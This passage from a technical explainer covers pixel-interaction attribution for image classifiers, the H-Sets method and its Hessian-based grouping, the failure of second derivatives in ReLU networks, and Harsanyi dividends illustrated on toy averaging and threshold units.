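The scores add up to 1 before rounding. Giving the wheel and the window half of the joint score each recovers the original map of 1/2 and 1/2. The pair scores therefore contain everything in the original map and also distinguish two units that the map cannot. The threshold unit still gets a separate score for each part, even though neither part has any effect alone, so these scores do not directly predict the effect of removing a part.

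Scoring every pair of pixels is impractical. A 224×224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of locations, while a 7×7 feature map has only 1,176. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and Bhusal, 2026) reduces the number by looking for interacting pairs and merging them into larger sets, using the segmentation program Segment Anything to guide the grouping. It finds the pairs with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which shows how the gradient at one pixel changes with the value of another.

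Second derivatives can miss interactions in ReLU networks. At (1, 1), the threshold unit is locally the linear function $a+b-1$, so its second derivatives are zero even though it needs both inputs. The second derivatives of the logit are also zero almost everywhere in any network made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling. A Hessian can find interactions in such a network only after a change such as replacing the ReLU with a smooth function. The class probability does have nonzero second derivatives, but the softmax creates interactions even when each logit only adds up local evidence.

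Mehrotra and colleagues score each set by combining gradients along a path with Harsanyi dividends, which measure a set's contribution beyond that of its smaller subsets. If we compute these dividends from the outputs with parts removed, they are 1/2 for each part and 0 for the pair in the averaging unit, and 0 for each part and 1 for the pair in the threshold unit. These values match how the two units work. In photographs, however, the segmentation program influences which pixels are grouped into a set, so a set that follows an object's outline is only partly evidence about the classifier.

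Even a correct interaction score describes the parts only in their current positions. A high score for a wheel and a window means that their effects on the output depend on each other, but it does not establish whether the network requires a particular arrangement. Moving the window below the wheel and measuring the output again would test this, provided that the edit does not introduce new edges that affect the network.
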